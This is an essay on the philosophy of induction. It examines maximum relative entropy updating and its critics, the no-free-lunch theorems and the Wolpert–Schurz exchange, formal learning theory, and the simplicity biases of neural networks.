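People need a rule for updating whatever prior they start from. Conditioning handles observations, and defenders of maximum relative entropy hold that their method handles constraints as well. Ariel Caticha, one of the method's most committed defenders, concluded in 2003 that no general rule exists. He changed his mind within three years, but the problem that had worried him was never fully resolved.

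### An axiom that protects something else

Under Caticha's third axiom, two systems that we consider independent remain independent unless new information connects them. Caticha noticed that preserving something else instead would be equally justified.

Suppose Anna and Ben are about to take an exam. We believe that they study together, so we expect their results to be similar.

| | Ben passes | Ben fails |
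|---|---|---|
| Anna passes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Anna fails | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Suppose two students each have a 0.6 probability of passing. We then learn that they have never met and that their results are independent. This isn't evidence about how good either student is, so it seems that each probability should stay at 0.6. Caticha made this idea into an alternative third axiom: information only about the correlation between two systems should not change our beliefs about either system considered alone.

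This axiom leads to a different entropy, Σ q log(p/q), which Caticha calls the dual. It is the relative entropy with p and q exchanged. If the results are independent, p is the product of a probability for Anna and one for Ben, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The dual therefore splits into a part about Anna and a part about Ben. Each part is largest when the student's probability stays at 0.6, so the four joint probabilities become 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16.

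Maximising the usual relative entropy instead raises each student's probability of passing from 0.6 to about 0.674, because relative entropy penalises putting a lot of probability where the prior had little. If both stayed at 0.6, the probability that exactly one student passes would rise from 0.2 to 0.48. Raising both to 0.674 limits that probability to 0.44 and makes the relative entropy slightly higher (−0.192 instead of −0.201).

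The dual fails too, because it can make independent events dependent when nothing we learned links them. Suppose we consider two coins fair and independent, then learn that each has a probability of 0.8 of landing heads. If we update each coin separately, the probability of two heads is 0.64. If we apply the dual to both coins together, it is 0.671, so heads on one coin becomes evidence of heads on the other.

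Caticha found the two axioms equally compelling, but no entropy satisfies both. He concluded that a method cannot preserve everything that the new information doesn't address, and that "some features take precedence over others". He still preferred the usual entropy, because preserving independence had worked across a huge range of physics and preserving the separate probabilities seemed much less useful.

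### From a family of entropies to one

By 2006 Caticha and Adom Giffin were defending a universal rule, but they had an older objection to answer. Shore and Johnson had claimed that consistency alone selects the relative entropy, but Karbelkar (1986), in *On the axiomatic approach to the maximum entropy principle of inference*, showed that consistency allows a wider class. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, examined the same claim and found that consistency allows a family of entropies proposed by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi.

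Caticha and Giffin accepted the criticism and built on it. They proved that their weaker third axiom, for systems *known* to be independent, allows only these entropies when the systems are identical:

S_η = [1 − Σ p (p/q)^η] / (η(η + 1)),

with one entropy for each value of η. It is easy to see why these give the same answer whether we treat the systems together or separately. When p and q are both products, the sum over all pairs of outcomes equals the sum for one system times the sum for the other, so we can find the best distribution for each system separately. Karbelkar had already seen this much, and had conjectured that nothing outside the family would work. As η approaches 0, the formula turns into the usual relative entropy.

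Next they argued that η cannot vary between people, because people with the same prior and the same information should reach the same conclusion. They also argued that it cannot vary between systems, because no single entropy would cover two independent systems with different values. But someone could update each system with its own value and multiply the results without contradicting themselves.

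The last step, setting η to 0, is empirical, since it relies on the success of thermodynamics. To carry that value from gases over to medicine, one must already trust an induction from one field to another, which makes the rule an odd foundation for inductive inference. (Caticha's later argument from large numbers of identical systems avoids this problem.)

As η approaches −1, the family's formula becomes the dual, so the dual satisfies the 2006 axiom, and it still preserves Anna's 0.6. The two demands that clashed in 2003 are now compatible, but together they select the dual rather than the relative entropy. But for a gas, the dual would replace Boltzmann's exponential with probabilities proportional to 1/(a + b × energy), which is not what physicists observe in equilibrium.

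### Fewer axioms

Later work derives the relative entropy in other ways. In *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, Toda (2011) modifies Jaynes's axioms and derives both the entropy rule and Bayes' rule from them. In *On Shannon-Jaynes Entropy and Fisher Information*, Dimitrov defends the relative entropy as the best criterion for updating.

Vanslette (2017), in *Entropic Updating of Probability and Density Matrices*, reduces the list to two criteria: locality and the stronger, 2003 version of the independence axiom. Earlier authors had needed three, four or five. Vanslette says the independence axiom "is not a consistency requirement" but a default. On its face, a default of keeping each system's own probabilities would be no less reasonable.

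Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, still gives priority to independence, so that scientists can study one system without considering the rest. He says this and his other criteria "are imposed by design", not required by nature.

The reason is a good one, but the case of Anna and Ben fits it poorly. Learning that Ben's result has no bearing on Anna's should let us ignore Ben, yet updating with the usual entropy changes our opinion of Anna. None of these derivations shows that the 2003 axiom is mistaken. They omit it on the grounds that the alternative has been more useful.

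### Judy Benjamin and the radio message

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen tested the entropy rule on a story instead of on axioms. The story comes from the film *Private Benjamin*, and *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 2013) retells it. Judy Benjamin's platoon belongs to the Blue Army and is lost during a war game. The terrain has a Blue half and a Red half, each split into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy assigns a probability of 1/4 to being in each of the four areas. Then, just before the radio goes dead, an officer at headquarters tells her that he can't be sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area.

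Van Fraassen asked many audiences how probable it now is that Judy is in Blue territory. People overwhelmingly answered that the probability is still 1/2, since the officer compared only the two Red areas. The relative entropy rule gives about 0.533.

The rule selects the distribution that departs least from the prior while satisfying the message, which requires a change only within Red territory. That change adds 0.131 to the total departure for each unit of probability in Red (log 2 minus the entropy of a split into 3/4 and 1/4), and more lopsided odds would add more. Moving some probability to Blue reduces this amount but is itself a departure from the prior. The total is smallest when Blue is e^0.131, or 1.14, times as probable as Red.

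| Odds between the two Red areas | Probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.533 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.591 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.654 |
| Certainty | 0.667 |

Van Fraassen wondered whether Judy, afraid of being in the enemy's headquarters area, was engaged in "wishful thinking". A worse problem than the surprising number is that the probability of Blue rises for any odds except even ones. If Judy knows in advance that a message of this form is coming, must she raise that probability before she hears it? This can't happen to someone who updates by conditioning, because the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each message, always equals the prior.

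The intuitive answer also has a problem, which van Fraassen credits to Peter Williams. If the officer had been certain about the Red half, he would in effect have ruled out one of the four areas. Conditioning on that leaves three equally probable areas, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue is 2/3. Someone who sticks to 1/2 at odds of 99 to 1, or a million to 1, has to jump to 2/3 at certainty, while the entropy rule's answer rises smoothly to 2/3. Van Fraassen took this as decisive against the intuitive answer and later endorsed the entropy rule along with a family of similar ones. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* also defends the entropy rule and argues that its opponents misapply assumptions about independence.

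Grove and Halpern defend the intuitive answer using only conditioning. They take the message to be a true report of what headquarters believes. Judy treats every way headquarters might divide its belief among the four areas as equally probable, and averages over them to form her own opinion. In this model, headquarters' probability for Blue is independent of the odds it would give within Red, so whatever odds Judy hears, her probability for Blue stays at 1/2. Grove and Halpern also read the officer's figure as rounded, so even extreme odds do not strictly exclude an area.

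They admit that the story leaves much open, such as what else the officer might have said, and that "equally probable" depends on how one describes the possible beliefs. But the story can also be filled in so that the entropy rule is right. Suppose the army drops 1,000 patrols at random, including Judy's, and then finds that exactly three-quarters of those in Red territory are in the Headquarters Company area. Such an uneven split is more likely among fewer patrols, so Red probably received fewer than half. About 533 patrols are likely to be in Blue, so Judy should give Blue a probability of about 0.533.

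The two versions have the same constraint and differ only in its origin, so a rule that takes in only the constraint cannot give both answers. Grove and Halpern conclude that a satisfactory mechanical rule of this kind "probably does not exist", and the two versions of the story seem to support this conclusion.

### Friedman and Shimony's conflict with conditioning

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found a similar clash in the maximum entropy method itself. *Entropic Inference* illustrates it with a three-sided die. If we know nothing about the die, the method gives each face a probability of 1/3. If we then learn that the expected score is 2, the probabilities stay the same. If we instead learn that it is 2.5, the probabilities of faces 1, 2 and 3 become 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616, and an expected score of 1.5 gives the same figures in reverse. The probability of face 2 falls below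 1/3 for every expected score except 2.

Suppose we regard every expected score from 1 to 3 as equally probable before learning its value. Our probability for face 2 then starts at 0.33 but averages 0.24 across the values we might learn. To avoid this mismatch, we would have to be certain from the start that the expected score is 2, even though we know nothing about the die. More strangely still, the same requirement applied to a physical system would imply that its temperature is infinite whenever we are totally ignorant about it.

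Caticha replies that a person who reasons this way has already assumed that the expected score is the quantity that matters, and so is not ignorant. If we renumber the faces, so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 1, the same reasoning makes the die biased against a different face, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer either numbering. He argues that knowing a quantity is relevant is information even if its expected value is unknown, while a person who knows neither has no information. For example, someone who knows that a gas is in equilibrium at an unknown temperature knows a good deal about it. Likewise, someone who knows that the expected score is the relevant quantity should give face 2 a probability below 1/3 from the outset.

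This resolves the paradox about total ignorance, but a harder case remains. Suppose we give each face a probability of 1/3 and hear that tomorrow a colleague will announce the die's expected score. Caticha allows us to use an expected value we happen to know, even if we can't tell whether it is relevant. We can therefore foresee that the probability of face 2 will fall or stay the same, whatever the colleague announces. We could lower it today, but our only reason would be that the announcement will concern the score and not some other quantity. Or we could assign probabilities to the possible announcements and condition on the one we hear, but then we wouldn't be using entropy to update.

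Judy is in the same position if she expects a message about odds. The entropy rule is useful but far from universal. It looks safest for news that nobody foresaw clearly enough to give a probability.

### Expected values and sample averages

In practice, people seldom learn an expected value. They have data, which they must turn into a constraint, usually by setting the expected value equal to the sample average. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, points out that there are various other ways.

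The usual way to apply maximum entropy is to set the expected value equal to the observed average, which gives absurd results when there is little data. Suppose we toss a six-sided die once and it shows 3. If we set the expected score to 3, maximum entropy makes 1 the most probable face on the next toss, with probability 0.25, and gives 3 a probability of only 0.17. If the die had shown 6, the same method would give another 6 a probability of 1.

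Jaynes tried to justify the usual way, with an argument that Uffink judged unsatisfactory. Caticha identifies what it left out. If we have reason to think that some quantity f matters, we can maximise entropy with its expected value left unknown. This produces a family of distributions proportional to q × e^(−λf), and we can estimate λ from n observations by Bayes' rule. At the most probable value of λ,

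expected value of f = sample average of f − (1/n) × (slope of the logarithm of the prior for λ).

Jaynes omitted the last term. It vanishes as n grows, which is why it did no harm in the Brandeis problem.

The problem is worse if we have no reason to think that f matters. We could also calculate the average of the squares, the cubes or anything else from the same data, and we don't know which of these averages to impose. Caticha accepts that his method gives no answer here, because "the entropic engine cannot even get started". This is a large limitation for a general method, because we very often start with a list of observations and no model.

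Uffink also thinks that whether entropy and conditioning conflict depends crucially on the choice of constraint. A sample average has a definite probability under each hypothesis, so we can condition on it, as van Enk did for Jaynes's die. Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating a sample average as though it fixed the expected value.

Even with genuine constraints, the user still has a decision to make, because the order in which they are applied can affect the result. Suppose we learn that the expected score of a six-sided die is 4.5, and update. We then learn that even and odd scores are equally probable, and update again. The expected score falls to 4.41, so the distribution no longer satisfies the first constraint. In the opposite order, the even-odd constraint changes nothing, and the expected-score constraint then raises the probability of an even score to 0.59. By contrast,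 conditioning on two observations gives the same result in either order.

Caticha answers that a new constraint, imposed alone, allows every distribution that satisfies it, including those that violate the old one. Anyone who thinks the old constraint still holds must impose both together. That is sound advice, but the rule can't determine which old information is still valid.

### Rényi and Tsallis entropies

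Rényi introduced his entropies in 1961, and the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed related ones for statistical mechanics in 1988. For updating, both kinds are equivalent to the family with the parameter η, so choosing η also means choosing among them. Three problems from this dispute show how much that choice matters.

| | η = −1 (dual) | η = 0 (usual) | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna passes, after news of independence | 0.600 | 0.674 | 0.792 |
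| Judy is in Blue, after odds of 3 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.556 |
| A six-sided die with expected score 4.5 shows a 6 | 0.392 | 0.347 | 0.310 |

The dual gives the answer most people want for both Anna and Judy. But it is hard to adopt as a general rule, because when an observation rules out a possibility, the dual is minus infinity for every candidate and cannot rank them.

The other entropies appeal to physicists because of the shape of the distributions they produce. Maximising the usual entropy with a constraint on the expected energy makes probabilities fall exponentially as energy rises. Other values of η give a power of (a + b × energy), which can leave far more probability for extreme values than an exponential does. In 2003 Caticha acknowledged that maximising these entropies seemed to give reasonable results in various physical examples. Three years later, he and Giffin ruled them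 out for inference but allowed that they might serve other purposes.

Power laws that fit the data are weaker evidence for a new updating rule than they may seem. Caticha and Giffin cite derivations of Tsallis's distributions from standard statistical mechanics, and a simple calculation shows how this can happen. The usual entropy gives a state of energy ε a weight of e^(−βε), where β is the inverse of the temperature. If the temperature is uncertain, we average over β. If β has an exponential distribution with mean b, the average weight is 1/(1 + bε), which is a power law. An observed power law may therefore come from ordinary systems with varying temperatures.

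Caticha's 2021 review cites criticisms of Shore and Johnson's axioms, along with replies to them. It also makes a practical argument against choosing an entropy for each system, because we most need a general method when we know little about a system, and then we couldn't tell which entropy to choose. This is a fair reason to want a single rule, but it doesn't favour any particular value of η. Forty years after Karbelkar's paper, Trésor and colleagues still needed conditions beyond consistency to single out the relative entropy. Someone can therefore accept consistency, reject the extra conditions and use a different entropy without contradicting themselves.

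## Can one method succeed on every problem?

People who update with different entropies may all be consistent, yet some will predict better than others. The most ambitious demand on a general method is that it predict well on every problem. The no-free-lunch theorems, the simplest of which can be proved just by counting, show that no method can do this from the data alone.

### Counting the functions that fit

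Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in which an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 through 18 to one of the same 19 numbers. We observe that it maps each of 4, 8 and 11 to itself, and we have to infer what it maps 0 to.

Each of the 16 unobserved inputs could have any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. If 0 turns into 7, the other 15 unobserved inputs can still have any output, which leaves 19¹⁵ functions. The count is the same for every other output of 0, so whatever a method answers, it is right for exactly one in 19 of the functions that fit. More data doesn't change this fraction. After 18 observations, 19 functions remain, one for each possible value of the last output.

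Most people would guess that the function leaves every number unchanged, so 0 turns into 0. But the remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after dividing by 19 also fits all three observations, and it turns 0 into 9.

According to learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from data works, it is better to choose from a small class of functions, because a small class is less likely to fit the data by luck. But this principle doesn't determine which small class to use. There are 361 functions of the form ax + b and 130,321 cubics, which seems to favour the simple guess, but there are also just 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, including the odd cubic.

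Holding back some observations as a test doesn't help either. If we draw functions at random from those that fit the first two observations and keep the ones that also fit the third, the functions we keep are still spread evenly over all 19 outputs for 0.

### Learning from past problems

Experience with earlier problems can refine a bias, such as an expectation of simple functions, but Ebtekar and colleagues argue by counting again that it can't supply the first bias. Suppose each earlier problem eventually revealed its whole function. We can number the problems and treat each whole function as a single output, of which there are 19¹⁹. Predicting the next problem's function is then the same kind of task as before, with more outputs. Even if the first thousand problems all had the answer "leave the number unchanged", each possible function would be the next problem's answer in equally many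 continuations.

This argument also applies to evolution. In a hypothetical population, each creature computes one fixed function from birth. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures that return it unchanged survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three correctly. But if the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in 19 will return a new input unchanged.

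Real evolution probably didn't start from such an even mixture. Molecules can form simple computing machines, so functions that simple mechanisms can compute would have been more common from the beginning. This explains how a bias toward these functions could exist before anything had learned it, but it doesn't explain why that bias should suit the next problem.

### What Wolpert's theorems compare

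In the 1990s David Wolpert proved much more general versions, which also cover methods that choose their answers partly at random. He counted errors only on inputs outside the training data, because a method can memorise the answers for the others. He proved that if we add up the probability that a method makes a given error over all target functions, the total is the same for every method. He also proved that if all target functions are equally probable, every method has the same chance of each error, whatever the training data.

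Schurz (2019), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, gives a short proof for yes-or-no forecasts of a sequence. For any method and any pattern of hits and misses, exactly one sequence of events produces that pattern, the one that matches the forecast at every hit and contradicts it at every miss. Over ten rounds, every method is therefore right every time on one of the 1,024 possible sequences, nine times on ten of them, and five times on 252. Roger White had tried to justify induction by claiming that sequences friendly to it far outnumber unfriendly ones. The theorem refutes this claim for any particular inductive method.

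Suppose the outcomes are 0 and 1, methods may forecast any number in between, and each round earns one point minus the distance between forecast and outcome. All methods then have the same average score over all possible sequences, but their best and worst scores can differ. For example, a rule that forecasts whichever outcome has been more common so far, or one half if they are tied, scores between 2.5 and 9.5 points over ten rounds. The opposite rule scores between 0.5 and 7.5. Both average 5, but only the opposite rule can score below 2.5. If the loss is the square of the distance, the averages can differ too. A constant forecast of one half loses 0.25 per round, while any method that always forecasts 0 or 1 loses 0.5 per round on average.

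Wolpert's best-known application concerns cross-validation, which tests several methods on data held back from training and keeps the best. Anti-cross-validation runs the same tests but keeps the worst method. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that neither has an advantage over the other without some assumption about how the candidate methods relate to the problems, and that nobody has formally stated that assumption. He doesn't recommend anti-cross-validation, and hardly any scientist would choose it.

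A larger example shows how such different procedures can have equal averages. Suppose a million inputs have labels of 0 or 1, exactly half of each, and a random sample of 1,000 contains 520 ones. Then 49.998% of the remaining labels are ones, so a rule that predicts the sample's majority label does very slightly worse than one that predicts its minority label. If 90% of all the labels were ones, the majority rule would be right 90% of the time and the minority rule 10%. Nearly balanced sets of labels vastly outnumber lopsided ones, so the majority rule's many tiny losses cancel its few huge gains. The equal averages therefore give little reason to be indifferent between the two rules unless one believes that all sets of labels are equally probable.

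### Methods that ask for a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object that averaging evenly over all targets amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They think Wolpert has to justify that assumption, and that his critics were wrong to take on the burden of proving a different one. They do accept a weaker statement, that any method that takes only data as input will fail in some situation where another such method succeeds.

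Many standard learning methods take in more than data. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, needs a set of classifiers from its user, and it picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training cases. Suppose there are N classifiers, and n training cases drawn independently from the same source as future cases. The chosen classifier's expected error rate is then at most

√(ln N / (2n))

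above that of the best classifier in the set. With a thousand classifiers and a thousand cases, this is about six percentage points. A procedure that picks the classifier with the most mistakes ends up, on average, within six points of the worst. A similar result holds for a simple kind of cross-validation that trains ten methods on half of a thousand cases and tests them on the other half. Its expected error rate is within five points of that of the best method trained on the same half.

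These guarantees hold for every target, including the ones Wolpert averages over, and they don't contradict his theorems. If the labels are random and there is an enormous number of inputs, nearly every classifier in a fixed set of a thousand is wrong about half the time, so choosing the best one gains almost nothing over choosing the worst.

Wolpert also objects that such guarantees hold the target fixed and average over possible training sets, whereas a user has one training set and doesn't know the target. The lost submarine example showed how much this difference can matter.

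Sterkenburg and Grünwald hold that each use of a learning method needs an assumption suited to the case, but that no single assumption about nature has to underlie them all. The philosopher Elliott Sober accused Hume of confusing the claim that every use needs some assumption with the claim that one assumption underlies every use. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's position is close to Norton's, except that Norton rejects general rules, while they keep such rules and treat the local facts as an input. They admit that the user must still justify the model, and that doing so may lead to an endless regress. The guarantees also assume that past and future cases come from the same source. Someone who accepts both the model and this assumption has a good reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite, but Hume's question now applies to the assumptions.

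### Wolpert and Schurz

Schurz's defence of meta-induction requires only access to other methods' forecasts, not a model. In a 2019 book he argued that the no-free-lunch theorems depend on a prior hostile to induction, the one that gives every sequence the same probability. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replied that nobody has to believe that prior, which is only a tool for comparing methods. One can instead average over all possible priors. If method A does better than B under some priors, it does correspondingly worse under the others. Saying that the real world isn't uniform therefore doesn't favour any method, and the user must argue for a particular prior.

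Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answered that this average reintroduces the uniform prior. If one prior gives rain a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, their even average is 0.5. An even average over all priors likewise gives every target the same probability. A method's expected score under an average of priors equals the average of its expected scores under each prior, so the second theorem repeats the first. Wolpert's proof relies on this symmetry, so Schurz seems right about the mathematics. Wolpert is right that the theorem doesn't require anyone to hold the uniform prior as a belief. But without that belief, the fact that as many priors favour one method as another doesn't imply that the methods are equally good choices.

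Part of the exchange was a misunderstanding. Wolpert thought Schurz was recommending the prior that gives every possible number of successes the same probability, and objected that statistical physics instead assigns equal probability to each detailed arrangement. Schurz denied recommending any single prior, and added that physicists' distributions describe objective chances, not what to believe before seeing any evidence.

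Wolpert and Schurz largely agree on why the regret bound for meta-induction is compatible with Wolpert's theorems. The theorems average each method's scores separately over all sequences, while the regret bound compares two methods on the same sequence and holds for every sequence. Two methods can have the same average even though only one of them ever does much worse than the other, because that one falls far behind on a few sequences and gets slightly ahead on many. Wolpert calls this a head-to-head distinction and accepts it as a free lunch. Schurz adds that the uniform prior gives probability zero to the set of infinite sequences on which meta-induction lastingly beats an inferior method, even though that set is uncountable.

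Wolpert still denies that this solves Hume's problem. In standard Bayesian decision theory, people choose the option with the best expected result according to their own probabilities, and a head-to-head advantage doesn't change that choice. He also considers the guarantee weak for real science, where researchers compare only a few theories at a time and seldom switch. He adds that for any rule that follows successful methods, some prior favours a rule that follows unsuccessful ones. Schurz grants this but replies that if the meta-inductivist can see the contrary rule's forecasts, she can add that rule to her pool of methods.

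Wolpert's argument from decision theory applies to people who have a prior they trust. Schurz addresses people without one, for whom a limit on how far they can fall behind the best available method is useful.

### How rare success is

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves stronger negative results without averaging. Suppose a method forecasts each bit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s from the bits before it, and succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. After its last mistake, every bit matches its forecast, so the bits up to that point determine the rest of the sequence. Finite strings of bits are countable, meaning they can be listed first, second, third and so on, but infinite sequences are not. Every method therefore succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

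A more lenient standard allows endless mistakes as long as their share shrinks to zero. Each method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences and fails on uncountably many, so Belot compares the two sets in another way, which we can picture as a game. Two players take turns extending a sequence, adding as many bits as they like. The first wants the method to learn the resulting sequence, and the second wants to prevent this. On each turn, the second player can add bits that contradict the method's forecasts until at least half of all the forecasts so far are wrong. The share of mistakes keeps returning to one half or more, so it never shrinks to zero. Mathematicians call a set of sequences meagre if the second player can always keep the result out of it, so the set of sequences that the method learns is meagre. Belot obtains similar results for forecasters who give probabilities and, with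 an adapted definition, for cases where both the method and the sequence must be computable.

There is also no best method. Given any method and a sequence it fails to learn, we can build another that forecasts this sequence as long as the data agree with it, and then switches to the original method. The new method learns this sequence and every sequence the original learns. A method that always forecasts the opposite of the original succeeds on an entirely different set of sequences.

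A meagre set of sequences can still have high probability, however. With probability 1, a fair coin produces a sequence in which the share of 1s approaches one half. The set of such sequences is also meagre, because the second player can keep adding long runs of 1s. Belot's results therefore show that every method fails in a great many cases, but not that a learner should expect to meet those cases.

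### Asking less of harder problems

In formal learning theory, which developed from work by Putnam and E. Mark Gold in the 1960s, the standard of success depends on the problem. Researchers work out what kind of success each problem allows, then look for a method that achieves it. Suppose we will see an endless series of ravens, each black or white.

| Question | Strongest guarantee |
|---|---|
| Is any of the first ten ravens white? | The right answer by a known time |
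| Are all the ravens black? | The right answer eventually, with at most one change of mind |
| How many are white, if we know the number is finite? | The right answer eventually, with no limit on changes of mind |
| Is the number of white ravens finite? | Settling on "yes" if that is true, but perhaps never settling if it is false |

For the second question, we answer "yes" until a white raven appears. No method can do better by declaring "yes" certain at some point, because the next raven could still be white. For the third, we give the number of white ravens seen so far.

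No method settles on the right answer to the fourth question in all cases. Suppose we see only black ravens until the method outputs "finite", then only white ones until it outputs "infinite", and so on. If the method ever stops changing its answer, it stops at the wrong one, and otherwise it never settles. However, a method that outputs "finite" after each black raven and "infinite" after each white one eventually settles on "finite" if there are only finitely many white ravens.

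A method that only has to succeed eventually can behave in silly ways, such as answering "no" to the second question for the first million black ravens. Counting changes of answer rules this out. A method that starts with "no" must eventually switch to "yes" if the ravens stay black, and must switch back if a white one appears.

Oliver Schulte applied this idea to Goodman's emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or they are green up to some unknown date and blue from then on. Someone who predicts green changes their mind at most once, when the first blue emerald appears. Someone who predicts a switch in 2050 may have to change their mind twice, first when 2050 passes without a switch and again when the switch comes later. This gives a reason to expect green that doesn't depend on which colour words we start with.

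The advantage of predicting green depends on which possibilities we take seriously. If emeralds might also turn blue in 2050 and green again later, predicting green could require two changes as well, and the advantage would disappear. The theory can identify the best method for a given problem, but someone still has to decide which possibilities the problem includes. It also sets no limit on how long the method will take to reach the right answer.

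### What neural networks favour

General-purpose AI models may look like counterexamples to this, since people use them for an enormous variety of tasks. Most rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The flexibility of these networks doesn't alone explain why they predict new cases well. People often point out that networks can approximate any function, but Ebtekar and colleagues note that histograms can too. To predict well, a network must also favour some of the patterns that fit its data over others.

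Several studies suggest that neural networks favour simple functions. In a 2025 study described by Sterkenburg, Chris Mingard and colleagues chose a network's parameters at random, without any training, and looked at which function of yes-or-no inputs it computed. The probability of a function fell roughly by half for each extra bit of complexity, which they measured with a standard data-compression algorithm. Different ways of choosing the parameters at random gave much the same result. With seven inputs, there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and if the rule held exactly, one with a complexity of 20 bits would be 2⁸⁰ times as probable as one with 100 bits.

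In 2024, Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible parameter settings produces functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random search for parameters that fit the data therefore tends to find one of these simpler functions. This agrees with experiments in which networks found by random search predicted new cases well.

In the same year, Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that such a bias explains how learning succeeds despite the no-free-lunch theorems. They attributed the success of a single kind of model across many fields to "low-complexity structure shared by real-world datasets and machine learning models". Andrew Gordon Wilson, a coauthor, has since described an approach in which a learner allows every pattern but has a soft preference for some.

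Ebtekar and colleagues agree that the shared structure matters, but ask what the complexity is measured relative to, and why we should expect the next dataset to have the same structure. Expecting it because past datasets had it is learning from past problems, and the counting argument applies to that too. They also point out that a soft preference leaves a learner flexible enough to fit the data, but protects it from fitting accidental patterns only if the preference suits the problem. Sterkenburg doubts that resemblance to one compression algorithm makes a network's bias universal. He thinks it would be more useful to find out which kinds of data the bias suits.

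Other researchers have tried to train a network to be general. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues generated artificial sequences by running random programs with a time limit, and trained a network to predict them. Because shorter programs come up more often, a network that predicts such sequences well should behave somewhat like Solomonoff's mixture, even though it has seen no real data. In 2026 Aditya Cowsik and colleagues extended the approach by letting the generator of random programs evolve together with the network. Also in 2026, Peter Shaw and colleagues trained a network to approximate a related principle, under which the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

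These networks predict well on sequences outside their training data. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the training data can't fully explain this, because infinitely many ways of predicting new sequences are consistent with any finite set of old ones. A bias that the network had before training must also contribute. If so, the experiments show that a network can acquire a broad range of predictive skills from artificial data, but not that it could do so without a suitable initial bias.

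### A general method or a suitable bias?

A learner can be extremely versatile and still handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. There are about 2⁸¹ functions from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. In any given language, fewer than 2⁴⁰ of them have descriptions shorter than 40 bits, which is less than one in a trillion of the total. A learner that mastered all of these would seem universal to people whose problems all had short descriptions. Averaged over the remaining functions, it would do very slightly worse than chance.

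The success of AI models on many unrelated tasks therefore suggests that the problems people care about have a good deal of structure in common, and that neural networks are well suited to it. This is a substantial discovery, and a much broader fact than the uniformity of bismuth. But it is still the kind of empirical fact that Norton thinks every induction needs.

It is also hard to tell how much of a model's success on a new task comes from its original bias, because the vast amount of text it trained on may contain a lot of information about a task that is new to its user. Mingard's untrained networks avoid this problem, but they compute functions of a few yes-or-no inputs, which are very different from the tasks that make AI models seem general.

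Sterkenburg and Grünwald's defence of standard methods is difficult to extend to deep neural networks. With empirical risk minimisation, the user can list the classifiers and ask whether a good one is likely to be among them. In a deep neural network, the method is much harder to separate from the model, so it is unclear which assumption the user would have to justify.
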